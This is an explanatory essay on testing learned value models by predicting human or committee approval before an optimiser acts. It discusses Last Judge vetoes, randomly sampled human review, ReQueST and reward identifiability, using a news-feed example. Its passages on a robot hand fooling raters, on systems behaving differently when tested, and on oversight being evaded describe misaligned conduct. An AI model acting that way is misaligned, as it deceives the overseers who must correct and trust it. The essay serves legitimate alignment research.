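# Testing an inferred value model with simulated human endorsement before an optimiser acts

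## What is being tested, and who is asked to approve?

An AI system that acts on people's behalf needs some account of what those people value. Few researchers expect to write one by hand. Even small errors in such a specification can lead to bad results, as the essay *What is ambitious value learning?* points out, so engineers usually infer it from data, such as the routes drivers take, the stars readers give, or which of two answers a rater picks. The result is a *value model*, a function that scores an outcome or a course of behaviour. Software can then search for the plan with the highest score and carry it out.

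Simulated endorsement checks that plan just before the action. The operator predicts whether a specified person or group would approve the plan if they saw it under stated conditions, and goes ahead only if the predicted answer is yes. Researchers have proposed several versions. Two things complicate treating a predicted yes as evidence that the value model is sound. Searching for the highest score tends to turn up plans unlike the ones people have rated. Carrying out a plan also changes the surroundings that the preferences came from, and sometimes the people too.

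Developers tune chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is closely related to this arrangement. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) breaks the method into three steps. Developers collect people's evaluations of the system's outputs, fit a reward function that imitates those evaluations, and train the system to produce outputs that the reward function scores highly. The evaluations are the human preference data, and the fitted reward function is a value model.

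The *optimiser* is whatever does the searching. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) reserves the word for systems that search internally through outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. A bottle cap is not an optimiser, even though it holds water in very well, because its designer did the searching. For a safety check, the relevant optimiser also carries out the plan it finds, and its *policy* is the rule that determines what it does in each situation. The last part is the *judge*, which is the real person, panel, or simulation of either that gives the verdict on a plan.

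### From choices and comparisons to scores

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour. The engineer has a record of situations and of what people chose to do in them, and looks for a reward function that would make those choices sensible. Write r(s, a) for the reward from taking action a in situation s. From r one can compute Q(s, a), which is the reward now plus the discounted value of everything that follows if the person goes on choosing well. People do not always take the best action, and they respond to things an observer cannot see, so the method attaches a probability to each choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard form:

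P(a in situation s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ)

The sum runs over every available action a′, and σ sets how noisy the choices are. As σ approaches zero, the person almost always takes the action with the highest Q. Fitting the value model means adjusting r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Engineers at Google Maps fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, in the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of. The resulting recommendations improved global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. But choices reveal only differences in Q between actions, so more than one reward function can account for the same behaviour.

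Comparisons ask less of the engineer, because people state directly which of two things they prefer. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents as the basis of the standard reward model. Each plan gets a score r, and the probability that a person prefers plan A to plan B depends only on the gap between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

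Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a one-point lead gives 0.73, and a two-point lead gives 0.88. To fit the scores, the engineer computes a loss for each answer people gave, equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model had assigned to that answer. If the model gave A a probability of 0.88, the loss is 0.13 when the person preferred A and 2.13 when the person preferred B. Training lowers the total loss. Adding ten points to every plan's score would not change these probabilities, which is one reason not to read a raw score as an absolute amount of value. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends three checks instead: accuracy on comparisons kept out of training, calibration (whether events given a probability of 0.8 happen about 80 per cent of the time), and the behaviour that results when a system uses the scores.

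The two methods have much the same underlying model. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats both demonstrations and comparisons as noisy choices from a set of options. When there are only two options, the first formula above becomes the second.

### A month of news, planned in advance

Suppose a publisher runs a news feed. It asks a random sample of readers to rate articles from 1 to 5 by how worthwhile they were, and fits a value model that predicts the rating any reader would give any article. An optimiser then plans a month of 600 articles, twenty a day, choosing the articles and order with the highest total predicted rating. Before the first day, the publisher shows the whole plan to a simulated reader, a language model given a real subscriber's profile and past ratings. The model predicts whether that subscriber would approve the plan. If it predicts approval, the publisher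 runs the plan.

Most of the components already exist. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a daily survey in which randomly chosen users of Facebook's short-video feed rate, from 1 to 5, how well a video matches their interests. Engineers reduced the answers to yes or no, trained a model to predict them, and now use its output in the ranking. Meta reports that the model predicts 71.5 per cent of answers correctly, compared with 59.5 per cent for the rule of thumb it replaced.

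Other platforms do similar things with mixed success. After a workshop with ranking engineers, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, reported that five of the seven platforms present already used surveys about single items. One platform put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at around 0.2, which corresponds to about 4 per cent of the variation. (These engineers also use the phrase "value model", but for something narrower, a weighted sum of predicted clicks, likes and the like.)

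Simulated readers are also in use. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a survey of recommender systems, covers language models that stand in for users, including one built to train news recommenders without real interactions. Designers of these simulators work mostly on the simulated user's profile and memory. The month-long plan with a veto is the hypothetical part of the example.

The publisher has ratings of single articles but now wants a judgement on a whole month of them. Those ratings can miss what people value in a feed as a whole. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults considered a feed's overall balance and diversity rather than just judging it post by post. They also distinguished what draws engagement from what they thought an ideal feed should prioritise.

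Adding up scores can also mislead because the sum leaves out what happens next. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compares a clip of a car speeding toward a brick wall, which stops before the crash, with a clip of a car that escapes a crash with a scrape. The sum of rewards favours the first clip, since nothing bad has happened yet, while most people would presumably favour the second. In a simple grid world, a model based on how far each clip fell short of the best available decisions predicted real people's preferences better than the sum did. A month of articles can likewise score well through its last day and leave readers in a worse position the day after.

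### What a yes could mean

A predicted yes from the simulated reader is little evidence that the value model predicts readers' verdicts. The yes is itself a forecast, so until somebody asks a real reader, the publisher has learned only that two forecasts agree. The publisher has better ways to test the model's predictions, such as holding back a few thousand ratings and comparing them with what the model predicts.

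People may approve a plan that does not deserve it. Readers, for example, may approve a month of articles that turn out to be false. Casper and colleagues stress that a reward function fitted to approval is not fitted to what is good, and that a system under training can exploit the difference. In one of their cases, people trained a robotic hand to grasp an object by judging flat images of the hand. It instead learned to fool them by moving into their line of sight, where it appeared to be in the right place. A test that perfectly predicted those people's verdicts would have passed the wrong behaviour.

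The optimiser may not stay acceptable after it acts. By day thirty, subscribers have read hundreds of articles that it chose for them, and they may now rate articles differently. The publisher refits the value model to the new ratings, and the optimiser plans a second month from the new scores. But the approval covered only the first month's plan, and it came from a simulation of a subscriber who had not yet experienced that plan.

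How much an approval tells us on any of these questions depends heavily on what the judge is based on. The publisher could fit the simulated reader to the same ratings that produced the value model. In the limiting case, the judge is the value model with a pass mark. The optimiser has already selected the highest-scoring plan, so that plan will pass if any plan can, and its approval is no evidence that the scores are right. An independent judge draws on a source the value model lacked, such as other readers, a different question, or a live panel.

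A judge can be more or less independent of the value model it tests. Engineers at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had often found significant differences between answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" A judge fitted to the second question therefore has information that a value model fitted to the first lacks, even if the same people answered both. A judge fitted to ratings that the publisher merely kept out of training is less independent, because those ratings come from the same survey of the same readers, and both the judge and the value model will lack whatever the survey missed.

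### Shift in plans and shift in verdicts

A test on one set of plans can fail to carry over to deployment in two ways. One is a *shift in plans*, in which the plans after deployment differ from those in the test but the verdict on any given plan stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates it with a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to sort cartoons, although what counts as a cat has not changed. In the feed, suppose the publisher checked its simulated reader on ordinary months, when about one article in fifty dealt with violent crime. Crime stories score slightly higher than the rest, so the optimiser plans a month in which twenty articles in fifty are about violent crime. Subscribers would judge such a month the same way as before, but the publisher has never compared the simulation with a real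 subscriber on anything like it.

In a *shift in verdicts*, known in statistics as concept shift, a person would give a different answer about the same plan after the optimiser has acted. For example, a subscriber would have rejected a month of crime-heavy coverage in September, but the publisher runs it anyway. By October the town seems dangerous to her and the coverage seems necessary, so she approves an identical plan for the month ahead. One month of the feed can easily produce both shifts, because the unusual plan also changes her verdict.

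The two shifts call for different remedies. To handle a shift in plans, the publisher can draw up some odd-looking months, show them to real subscribers on paper, and compare their verdicts with the simulated ones. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls a shift in verdicts the hardest kind for any model that learns from examples, because no model can be robust to arbitrary changes in how inputs relate to labels. It says any remedy will probably need a later round of learning, possibly with newly labelled examples. For the feed, those labels would have to come from subscribers who have already read the month's articles, and there are no such subscribers before the optimiser acts.

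### Why ask before acting

Publishers usually find out whether people like a new feed by giving it to some of them. Meta tried its survey model on more than 10 million users, and Cunningham and colleagues say that a typical experiment before a launch lasts one to two weeks. For a change that the publisher can reverse, this method is hard to improve on, because real readers judge the feed. But a trial is itself an action, and its effects may persist after the publisher restores the old software.

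A field experiment on the social network X gives some reason to take that seriously. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved an index of views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off had no comparable effect on those who had already been using it, though that group was about three times as large. Users who had started following conservative activists because of the algorithm kept following them after it was switched off, which helps to explain the asymmetry.

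The effect is small, and party identification did not change. No one in the experiment switched from one feed to the other and back, so the persistence is inferred from two separate groups. Gauthier and colleagues measured political opinions, and their data don't show whether ratings of articles would follow the same pattern. Still, a publisher who had run the month as a trial could not count on its readers returning to how they were in September once it switched the optimiser off.

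Researchers who cannot run live experiments on the long-term effects of feeds mainly rely on closed-loop simulation, according to *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026). In these simulations, the recommender's output changes the simulated users, and their reactions feed back into the recommender. Economists have used simulation in place of live experiments for longer. Rawat and Rust describe "crash testing" a government policy on a computer before it is enacted. Their example is Denmark's tax on new cars, which has been among the highest in the world for so long that past data hardly show what a lower rate would do. Gillingham and colleagues inferred car buyers' preferences under the high tax and used them to simulate the effects of lower taxes. Rawat and Rust recommend crash testing only where the model is credible. The Danish model had to predict responses to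 tax rates with almost no precedent, and the publisher's simulated reader must likewise predict responses to a month of news not yet published.

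## How would a predicted human vet a plan before it is carried out?

Checking a plan in advance means replacing something real with a prediction. The publisher replaces the reader with a prediction of her. An operator could instead keep a real reader and predict the outcome, so that she judges a month of news and its effects before any of it has happened. Either prediction can be wrong, and researchers' designs differ widely in how anyone would discover the error.

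### The Last Judge

An early design, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), proposes that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown further together. In the simplest case, Fred asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond. The AI knows that the diamond is in box B, so it concludes that Fred wants box B. Making such inferences for billions of people, on moral questions that none of them has yet thought to ask, could go wrong in ways the programmers did not foresee. Yudkowsky therefore considers a check before the AI acts. The programmers could appoint a Last Judge, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the extrapolated outcome and return a single bit, 1 to go ahead or 0 to stop.

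Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, explains why the judge should give only a one-bit answer. Suppose the ancient Greeks had built such an AI and looked at the future it was about to bring about. The lack of glorious deaths in combat would have horrified them, and they would have been tempted to override the result. If they had refused to look in order to avoid that temptation, a programming mistake might have turned their world into paperclips. The one-bit answer is a compromise that lets the judge stop a disaster but tells the programmers nothing about the rejected future, so they cannot edit it to their taste. The entry even imagines the volunteer in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0.

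The limit also matches another part of Yudkowsky's proposal, which requires much less agreement among people to prevent something than to bring it about. Arbital warns that a simulated future could include material that hacks the mind of whoever looks at it. The limit may contain this danger, because the material could not spread to the programmers if only one bit leaves the room, but a judge whose mind had been hacked might well return a 1.

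If the predicted human can answer only yes or no, nobody can debug the system. A publisher who heard only "no" from a subscriber would not know whether she objected to the crime coverage, the order of the articles or the number of them. The natural response is to change something and ask again, but doing so weakens the test. Arbital makes a related point about projects that keep redefining the extrapolation: after a dozen tries, the version that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden. Suppose a judge catches nine bad designs in ten. If the programmers submit twelve bad designs and the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72 per cent.

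A single look may not be reliable either. Yudkowsky imagines a future that lets infants develop according to their own wishes, so that they never become human adults. The judge sees weeping parents, reads sage philosophical justifications, and has to decide whether to shut down the AI. Yudkowsky doesn't expect that he would get ten out of ten such questions right. He also worries that the judge would give people from the past a veto over the future. His general rule is to trust nothing until you have seen it work better than you do, but he leaves open whether that requires a Last Judge, and calls one "nontrivial to set up safely".

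So far the judge has been a living person, but Arbital also describes a version in which software predicts the judge as well. The software first works out what everyone on Earth would want after extrapolation. It then extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contribution, and lets them accept or reject the result, but not amend it. If they reject it, the software repeats the exercise without the wishes of any extrapolated person who would override everyone else's wishes if given the power. The contributors vote again, and if they reject the new result, the AI shuts down.

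This version needs two awkward deletions. The software has to remove any concern about the coming vote from its model of everyone on Earth, because otherwise the vote would influence what it is supposed to check. An accurate model of the contributors would also include any calculation that they might do better in a later round. The software has to remove this too, because the designers want to know whether the contributors find the outcome too horrible to allow, and a tactical vote would not show that.

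### Consulting a real person at random

A Last Judge rules once, on everything, but systems that trade assets or operate machinery make far too many decisions for that. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed a different arrangement for them in an essay that appears as Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*. Whenever the system needs feedback, it flips a biased coin that comes up heads with a small probability, say 0.001 per cent. If the coin comes up heads, the system gives a person the relevant context and asks for feedback; otherwise it asks nobody. In both cases it predicts the feedback the person would give if the coin came up heads, and uses that prediction in deciding what to do.

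The real person therefore need not control even the decisions on which the system consults them, and their answer can arrive long after the system has acted. Their answer is used to check the forecast. If nobody ever asked the person, there would be no observed answer to compare with it. The system instead forecasts what the person will say if the coin comes up heads, which happens about once in every 100,000 decisions. Christiano describes the consultation as a concrete experiment for the predictor to predict.

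This works only if the predictor cannot tell how the coin will land, which Christiano assumes. If it could, its forecasts might be excellent on the decisions that a person reviews and poor on the rest, and the records would still look perfect. The randomness also makes the reviewed decisions a fair sample, which they would not be if the reviewer picked whatever looked interesting or if the system asked for help only when it was unsure.

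The arrangement takes little human time. A system that makes a million decisions a day would consult a person about ten times, which at half an hour each is five hours of work. Christiano counts the slow pace as an advantage, since the reviewer can spend hours on a choice that the machine made in seconds, and the reviewer could even be a whole electorate. He would not reduce the consultations to zero, because people who never review anything forget how to do it and because the predictor needs data. A good predictor would not need much, just as anyone who hears a person ask for care with some boxes can guess that this person will object to a plan that involves dropping them.

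Leaving out the experiment can lead the model to predict something other than the person's verdict. Trott, in *Alignment*, suggests telling a very good language model to do what a chosen person, after careful thought and before the system became superhuman, would have wanted it to do. A commenter replied that a model trained on internet text would instead predict what text would be likely to follow that instruction on the internet. Given the heading "Notes From a Prompt Factory", a better model would write more convincing fiction about such a factory, because no real notes from one exist. Trott answered that these models can be seen as absorbing the knowledge of millions of authors. That may be so, but knowledge about people helps the check only if the model applies it to the right question. The commenter was discussing a model without further training. Recorded verdicts from real consultations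 are one way to train a model on the right question and to test whether the training worked.

Christiano says that with a strong predictor, every failure is either a prediction error or a failure that would also have happened under a real overseer. The publisher's simulated reader can fail in both ways. It might approve a month of articles that the real subscriber would have rejected, or it might correctly predict her approval of articles that turn out to be false. Consulting the subscriber at random can reveal the first failure, but the second would be counted as a success because the prediction matches her verdict.

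A weak predictor will let through mistakes that a person would have caught, but Christiano argues that the system's failures won't come from having different preferences from its overseer. That holds only if the system acts on the predicted feedback, and he concedes that all oversight requires the system to cooperate. He regards the predictor as a minor addition to the many things that can already break, such as the communication channel or the overseer's own understanding. He suggests that before trusting the predictor, operators can record the circumstances of some decisions, have people deliberate on them at length, and test whether the AI or another human better predicts their conclusions. The publisher could do this with a few dozen subscribers.

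Random consultations measure common errors much better than rare ones. After thirty days, the system that makes a million decisions a day would have about 300 reviewed cases. If every forecast matched the reviewer's answer, the operator could be roughly 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all forecasts were wrong, which would still allow nearly 10,000 wrong forecasts a day. If the system made one disastrous decision each day, it would take on average 100,000 days, or more than 270 years, for the coin to select one for review.

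### Labelling behaviour that never happened

A person can judge invented bad cases instead of waiting for real ones. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes ReQueST, a method that generates behaviour on a computer and asks a person to label it before the system acts. Software first records what happens when a system moves at random in a training environment, and learns from those records to predict what follows each action. It then uses the resulting model to compose hypothetical trajectories, which are sequences of situations and actions that nobody has carried out. The person marks each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and a group of neural networks learns to predict the marks.

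Each mark has a fixed reward, so the predicted marks give a value model:

r(step) = P(good) × R(good) + P(neutral) × R(neutral) + P(unsafe) × R(unsafe)

Suppose a good step scores 1, a neutral step 0 and an unsafe step −10. A step that the networks consider 80 per cent likely to be good and 20 per cent likely to be unsafe then scores −1.2. Once the person is satisfied with the model's outputs, a planner uses the scores to choose what the system does.

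Most of the ingenuity lies in choosing what to show the person. Reddy and colleagues generate four sorts of trajectory:

- those on which the networks disagree most, because a label there is likely to change the value model;
- those with the highest predicted reward, to catch behaviour that scores well and that the person would dislike;
- those with the lowest predicted reward, to check whether the model has the right idea of what is unsafe;
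- those least like anything the person has labelled so far.

Left to itself, such a search can produce nonsense, so the method looks for the trajectory τ with the largest value of

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

Here J measures one of the four properties and p is the trajectory's probability under the learned model of the environment. The constant λ sets how strongly improbable trajectories are penalised. If λ is zero, the person may see trajectories that make no sense and would never occur. If λ is very large, the person sees only ordinary behaviour and the labels reveal little.

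The trolley problem illustrates why unusual cases are worth the effort. A runaway train can stay on its track or switch to another, and the person must say which is right. If every training case has an empty track, or fewer people on the current track than on the other, someone who counts lives and someone who refuses to divert harm onto others will give the same answers. A value model trained on those answers has no basis for distinguishing the two people. Their answers differ when there are five people on the current track and one on the other.

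The trajectory with the highest predicted reward matters most for a safety check because it is closest to the plan an optimiser would pick. In the news feed example, it would be the crime-heavy month. The publisher would show that month to a subscriber, record her objections article by article, and use them to refit the value model, whereas a Last Judge could only have rejected the plan.

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on recognising handwritten digits, steering a point through a two-dimensional space and playing a car-racing video game. In the steering task, the value model classified every unsafe state as unsafe, and the deployed system never entered one. Methods adapted from earlier research learned about no unsafe states, and systems trained with them failed 75 per cent of the time. Reddy and colleagues also report that ReQueST achieved at least twice the final performance of those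 methods in environments with different starting situations.

The gap is large, but software stood in for the person in these experiments. The method assumes a user who knows the rewards and recognises unsafe states, so the results show how well ReQueST chooses its questions when the answers are good, but not whether a real person could reliably label an unfamiliar trajectory. The test environments also had the same dynamics and true reward as the training environment, and differed only in where the system started. In the terms used earlier, ReQueST was built for a shift in plans and does not address a shift in verdicts. Its questions involve no real actions, but the random movement at the start does. Reddy and colleagues note that safe demonstrations by an expert could replace that movement.

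*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) still uses this approach. It learns a simulation of the environment from earlier recordings, generates behaviour inside it, and fits a reward function to people's preferences between behaviours and their justifications for them. The paper describes ReQueST as the closest existing method, but contrasts it as one that repeatedly generates trajectories, collects feedback on them, and retrains the reward model used to generate the next ones. Each round takes people's time, but retraining changes which plans score highest, and without another round nobody would look at the new top-scoring plans.

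### Would an accurate forecast make the meeting unnecessary?

All these designs rely on real people, if only occasionally. Charlie Steiner, commenting on *Human-AI Complementarity* (2024), a post by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, argued that good enough prediction would make this unnecessary. The post recommends combining human and AI raters to oversee AI systems, either by giving human raters an AI assistant or by choosing whichever of their separate judgements is likely to be more reliable. It also claims that humans are "definitionally" accurate about human values.

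Steiner objected that people answer the same question differently in different contexts, that they sometimes disagree with their own answers when asked about them, and that they may even prefer a non-human process to decide. Bridgers and colleagues replied that they had meant something narrower. They argued that a value counts as human only if humans hold it, so an AI's action does not fit human values if no human would endorse it even under the best conditions. To improve the conditions, they proposed that carefully selected people could deliberate over a series of questions, an AI could turn their answers into a proposed constitution for its own behaviour, and the people could then criticise the draft.

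That reply led Steiner to the idea of a predicted committee. He argued that a committee reviewing an AI's proposal is a physical system, so an AI that predicts physical systems well can predict the committee. Before an important decision, the AI could predict what the committee would say about the proposal at a given time and use that as feedback. If the prediction is accurate, the people don't need to meet. Steiner added that a real committee is more exposed to manipulation than a prediction inside the AI's own decision-making.

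Bridgers and colleagues asked how anyone would know that the predictions were accurate. They said people would need to give some input to evaluate them, but could give less later if the evaluation went well. They would still want people involved from time to time, because values change and systems drift. A system that can tell when it is being tested might also behave differently in deployment.

The two positions are closer than the tone of the exchange suggests. Steiner's conclusion depends on the prediction being accurate, and Bridgers and colleagues accept that proven accuracy would reduce the need for people. Bridgers and colleagues ask who would prove it, and that remaining question seems to me decisive for anyone who wants to treat a predicted yes as evidence.

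 Christiano's coin offers a partial answer, since it compares the forecast with a real committee on a small random share of proposals.

The inconsistency Steiner complains about limits how much agreement such a comparison can show. If committees drawn from the same pool would approve a proposal nine times in ten, a predictor that knows these odds exactly and forecasts approval will still disagree with one real committee in ten. The operator also has to specify which committee to predict, what its members have read and how the proposal is presented to them. Prediction doesn't remove the risk of manipulation either, because if a committee would be misled into approving a proposal, an accurate predictor will forecast approval.

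In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a paper that followed the post, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and AI raters check the facts in AI outputs, a task with right answers. Combining the two sets of ratings according to the AI rater's confidence worked better than using either alone. A publisher could apply this rule by accepting the simulated reader's confident verdicts and asking real subscribers about the rest. It would not learn when the simulation was confident and wrong, though, unless it also asked subscribers about a random sample of the confident verdicts. The result may not generalise far. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an open question whether such combinations can beat both humans and AI on realistic tasks.

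### A judge with the same blind spot

A prediction can also accurately describe the wrong person. Cederborg's *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* considers giving an off switch to an extrapolated person, the mind that results when a procedure makes a real individual, Steve, wiser and better informed. Every such procedure relies on assumptions about what a human mind is. If one is wrong, the procedure might start from something that depends on the details of Steve's neurons but is not Steve. In the paper's example, the resulting mind understands exactly what has happened and dislikes the goal that the designers have given the AI. It still lets the launch go ahead because, not having come from a human, it is even more uncomfortable about blocking something that humans began.

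Nobody else intervenes. Steve does not understand what is wrong with the goal or the procedure, or he would not have joined the project. The AI has no reason to object, because its goal is determined by the designers' definitions, including their mistakes.

The story is contrived, and Cederborg does not estimate how likely anything like it is, but the underlying worry is easier to accept. If the designers define both the AI's goal and its judge by extrapolating people, both can depend on the same unexamined assumption, even when the two procedures differ. As a precaution, designers might require the extrapolated judge to approve of the procedure that produced it. This can make matters worse, because a mind that noticed the shared mistake would probably reject the procedure, so the requirement tends to exclude the judges who could have warned them.

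The publisher could make this kind of error with ordinary technology. It might fit the value model to one group of readers and the simulated reader to another, using different software. If both models assume that a reader's opinion of an article does not depend on what she read the day before, neither will detect that a month of reading is gradually making her anxious. Separate data would not help, because both models share the assumption. A living judge, as in Yudkowsky's original proposal, avoids the errors of extrapolation, but a person in Steve's position would still miss the problem.

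Cederborg also has simpler worries. The switch might fail for ordinary engineering reasons. Reckless designers who feel certain about their goal might remove it. Careful designers might disable it after several vetoes, if they mistook the vetoes for a malfunction and feared that a rival was about to launch something worse. A one-bit answer makes this mistake easier, because a 0 from a broken judge looks the same as a 0 from a working one.

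Cederborg accepts that an extrapolated judge could catch failures of implementation and might also recognise a bad goal. He argues only against relying on it. He compares it to a seatbelt, which helps a sensible driver but endangers one who believes it makes crashes harmless. He also compares it to brakes, which prevent crashes and so can let a driver reach a place where something worse happens. A judge that catches only failures of implementation could likewise help designers build exactly what they intended when the goal itself was bad.

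## Can approval in one environment show which values a model holds?

Even if the publisher's simulated reader always predicted a real subscriber's verdict, a yes would show only that subscribers approve the plan. The value model scores every possible plan, and very different value models can recommend the same one. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example. A user prefers A to B and B to C, while the system has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. As long as the system can reach A, it goes there and the user is satisfied. If A becomes unreachable, the system goes to C, which the user likes least.

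Watching the system reach A a thousand times would not reveal the mistake. Statisticians call this problem a lack of *identifiability*. A reward function is identifiable from some kind of data if an unlimited supply of that data would be enough to recover it, or at least one that leads to the same behaviour. Where identifiability fails, collecting more approvals does not help. Whether the failure matters depends on how the reward functions that fit the data equally well differ from each other.

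### Differences that never matter

Some differences are harmless. Doubling every reward doubles the total for every policy and leaves their ranking as it was. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell described a much larger family of harmless changes, known as potential shaping. The engineer picks any function Φ that gives each situation a number, its potential, and changes the reward for each step as follows:

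R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the situation before action a, and s′ is the situation after it. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second step, discounted once, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), whose last term cancels the γΦ(s₁) from the first. The same cancellation happens at every later step, so in a run without end only −Φ(s₀) is left, which depends only on where the system starts. Every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. The argument does not use the *dynamics*, the probabilities with which actions lead to one situation or another, so it holds for any dynamics. Potential shaping is therefore a policy-invariant transformation. This is a property of reward functions and does not imply that people's responses stay the same when the policy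 changes.

Engineers use shaping to give a learning system hints, but a careless hint can ruin the result. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the 1999 paper, describes a bicycle that moves along a row of positions towards a goal worth 100 points and loses 1 point per move. If the engineer adds 3 points for each move in the right direction, going forward and back again earns 2 − 1 = 1 point, so the bicycle does better by circling for ever than by reaching the goal. In a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm saw a simulated bicycle do this, riding in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Giving the positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 fixes the problem, because a move back then loses the 3 points that the move forward gained.

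Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any other change to the reward function, apart from rescaling, can make the best policy worse in some environment unless the engineer knows more about the dynamics.

If the publisher's value model differs from readers' true values only by scaling and shaping, a test that misses the difference does no harm, though this may not hold for plans that end. When a run stops after n steps, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) remains in the total. With a discount factor of 0.99 a day, this term is still about 74 per cent of the final potential after thirty days, so the shaped model may rank two alternative months of news differently from the original. The engineer can prevent this by setting the potential to zero at the end.

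### A gamble with the right average

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions would remain possible given unlimited data of each kind. They grouped reward functions that would generate exactly the same data. The data are good enough for a given purpose if every function in the group gives the same answer for that purpose. Many kinds of data, including noisy demonstrations and noisy comparisons, are good enough for finding the best policy in the environment that the data came from.

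Besides shaping, members of these groups can differ by what Skalse and colleagues call *S′-redistribution*, which moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. This is harmless only while the probabilities of those results stay fixed.

Suppose the publisher can open a comment section under a local story (action a) or publish the story without comments (action b). Action a is equally likely to lead to a useful discussion (outcome X) or a quarrel (outcome Y), while action b is worth 8 points for certain. The value model gives the discussion and the quarrel 10 points each, but their true values are 20 and 0.

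| | X | Y | a, equal odds | a, Y 90% likely | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| True values | 20 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 8 |

At equal odds, a is the recommended action in both rows. Subscribers would endorse opening the comments, and they would be right. Their endorsement cannot distinguish the two rows. Asking them to score the action instead of just approving it would not help, because they would give it 10, the same score it has in the value model.

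Then the optimiser runs its month of crime stories, which draws an angrier crowd to the comments and raises the chance of a quarrel to 90 per cent. The value model still scores a at 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, but its true value is now 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 0 = 2. The optimiser keeps opening the comments, losing an average of 6 points per story compared with b. This choice became wrong once the chance of a quarrel passed 60 per cent, where the true value of a falls to 8, the same as b.

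People's opinions of discussions and quarrels are the same as before in this example. The mistake comes from the value model, which does not distinguish between the outcomes whose odds have changed. The optimiser can still choose a even with an exact forecast of the new odds.

The loss could also be much larger. Any values for X and Y that add up to 20 fit a score of 10 at equal odds. If X were worth 147.5 and Y −127.5, opening the comments would be worth −100 at the new odds. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that whenever an action's dynamics change, for any chosen value, some reward function fits all the old data and gives the action that value under the new dynamics. Their proof uses one equation for the old odds and one for the new, which always have a solution because the odds differ. The result applies to anything that can be computed from Q, the value of taking an action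 and then continuing well. This includes most of the data engineers use to infer preferences.

This is a worst case, and a publisher usually knows a little more than the theorem assumes. If every outcome must lie between 0 and 20, an action worth 10 at equal odds is worth between 2 and 18 once Y is 90 per cent likely. The theorem also allows the reward for a step to depend on how the step turns out. Skalse and colleagues note that S′-redistribution disappears if rewards depend only on the situation and the action, and Q then identifies the reward function. That would not help the publisher here, because even if it treated the discussion and the quarrel as situations with their own rewards, it would need the value of being in each, and a verdict on action a gives only the average.

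### Asking about the outcomes

The publisher could expose the error at once by asking subscribers whether they would rather have a story with a quarrel under it or a story without comments. The value model predicts that they will choose the quarrel, which it scores at 10 against 8 for no comments, but they choose the story without comments, which they value at 8 against 0 for the quarrel. Asking them to choose between the discussion and no comments would not reveal the error, because the value model ranks the discussion higher, as the subscribers do. Asking them to compare X and Y directly works well. The value model scores the two equally, which implies an even split, so if ten subscribers answer independently and all choose X, the model had given that result a probability of about one in a thousand.

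Skalse and colleagues show that the engineer could use unlimited comparisons to recover the reward for every step that is possible in the environment, without any ambiguity from shaping. This result assumes that people compare fragments of behaviour of every length, down to single steps, and that the noise in their answers follows the Bradley–Terry pattern. The comparisons would still give no information about steps that are impossible now but that the optimiser might later make possible.

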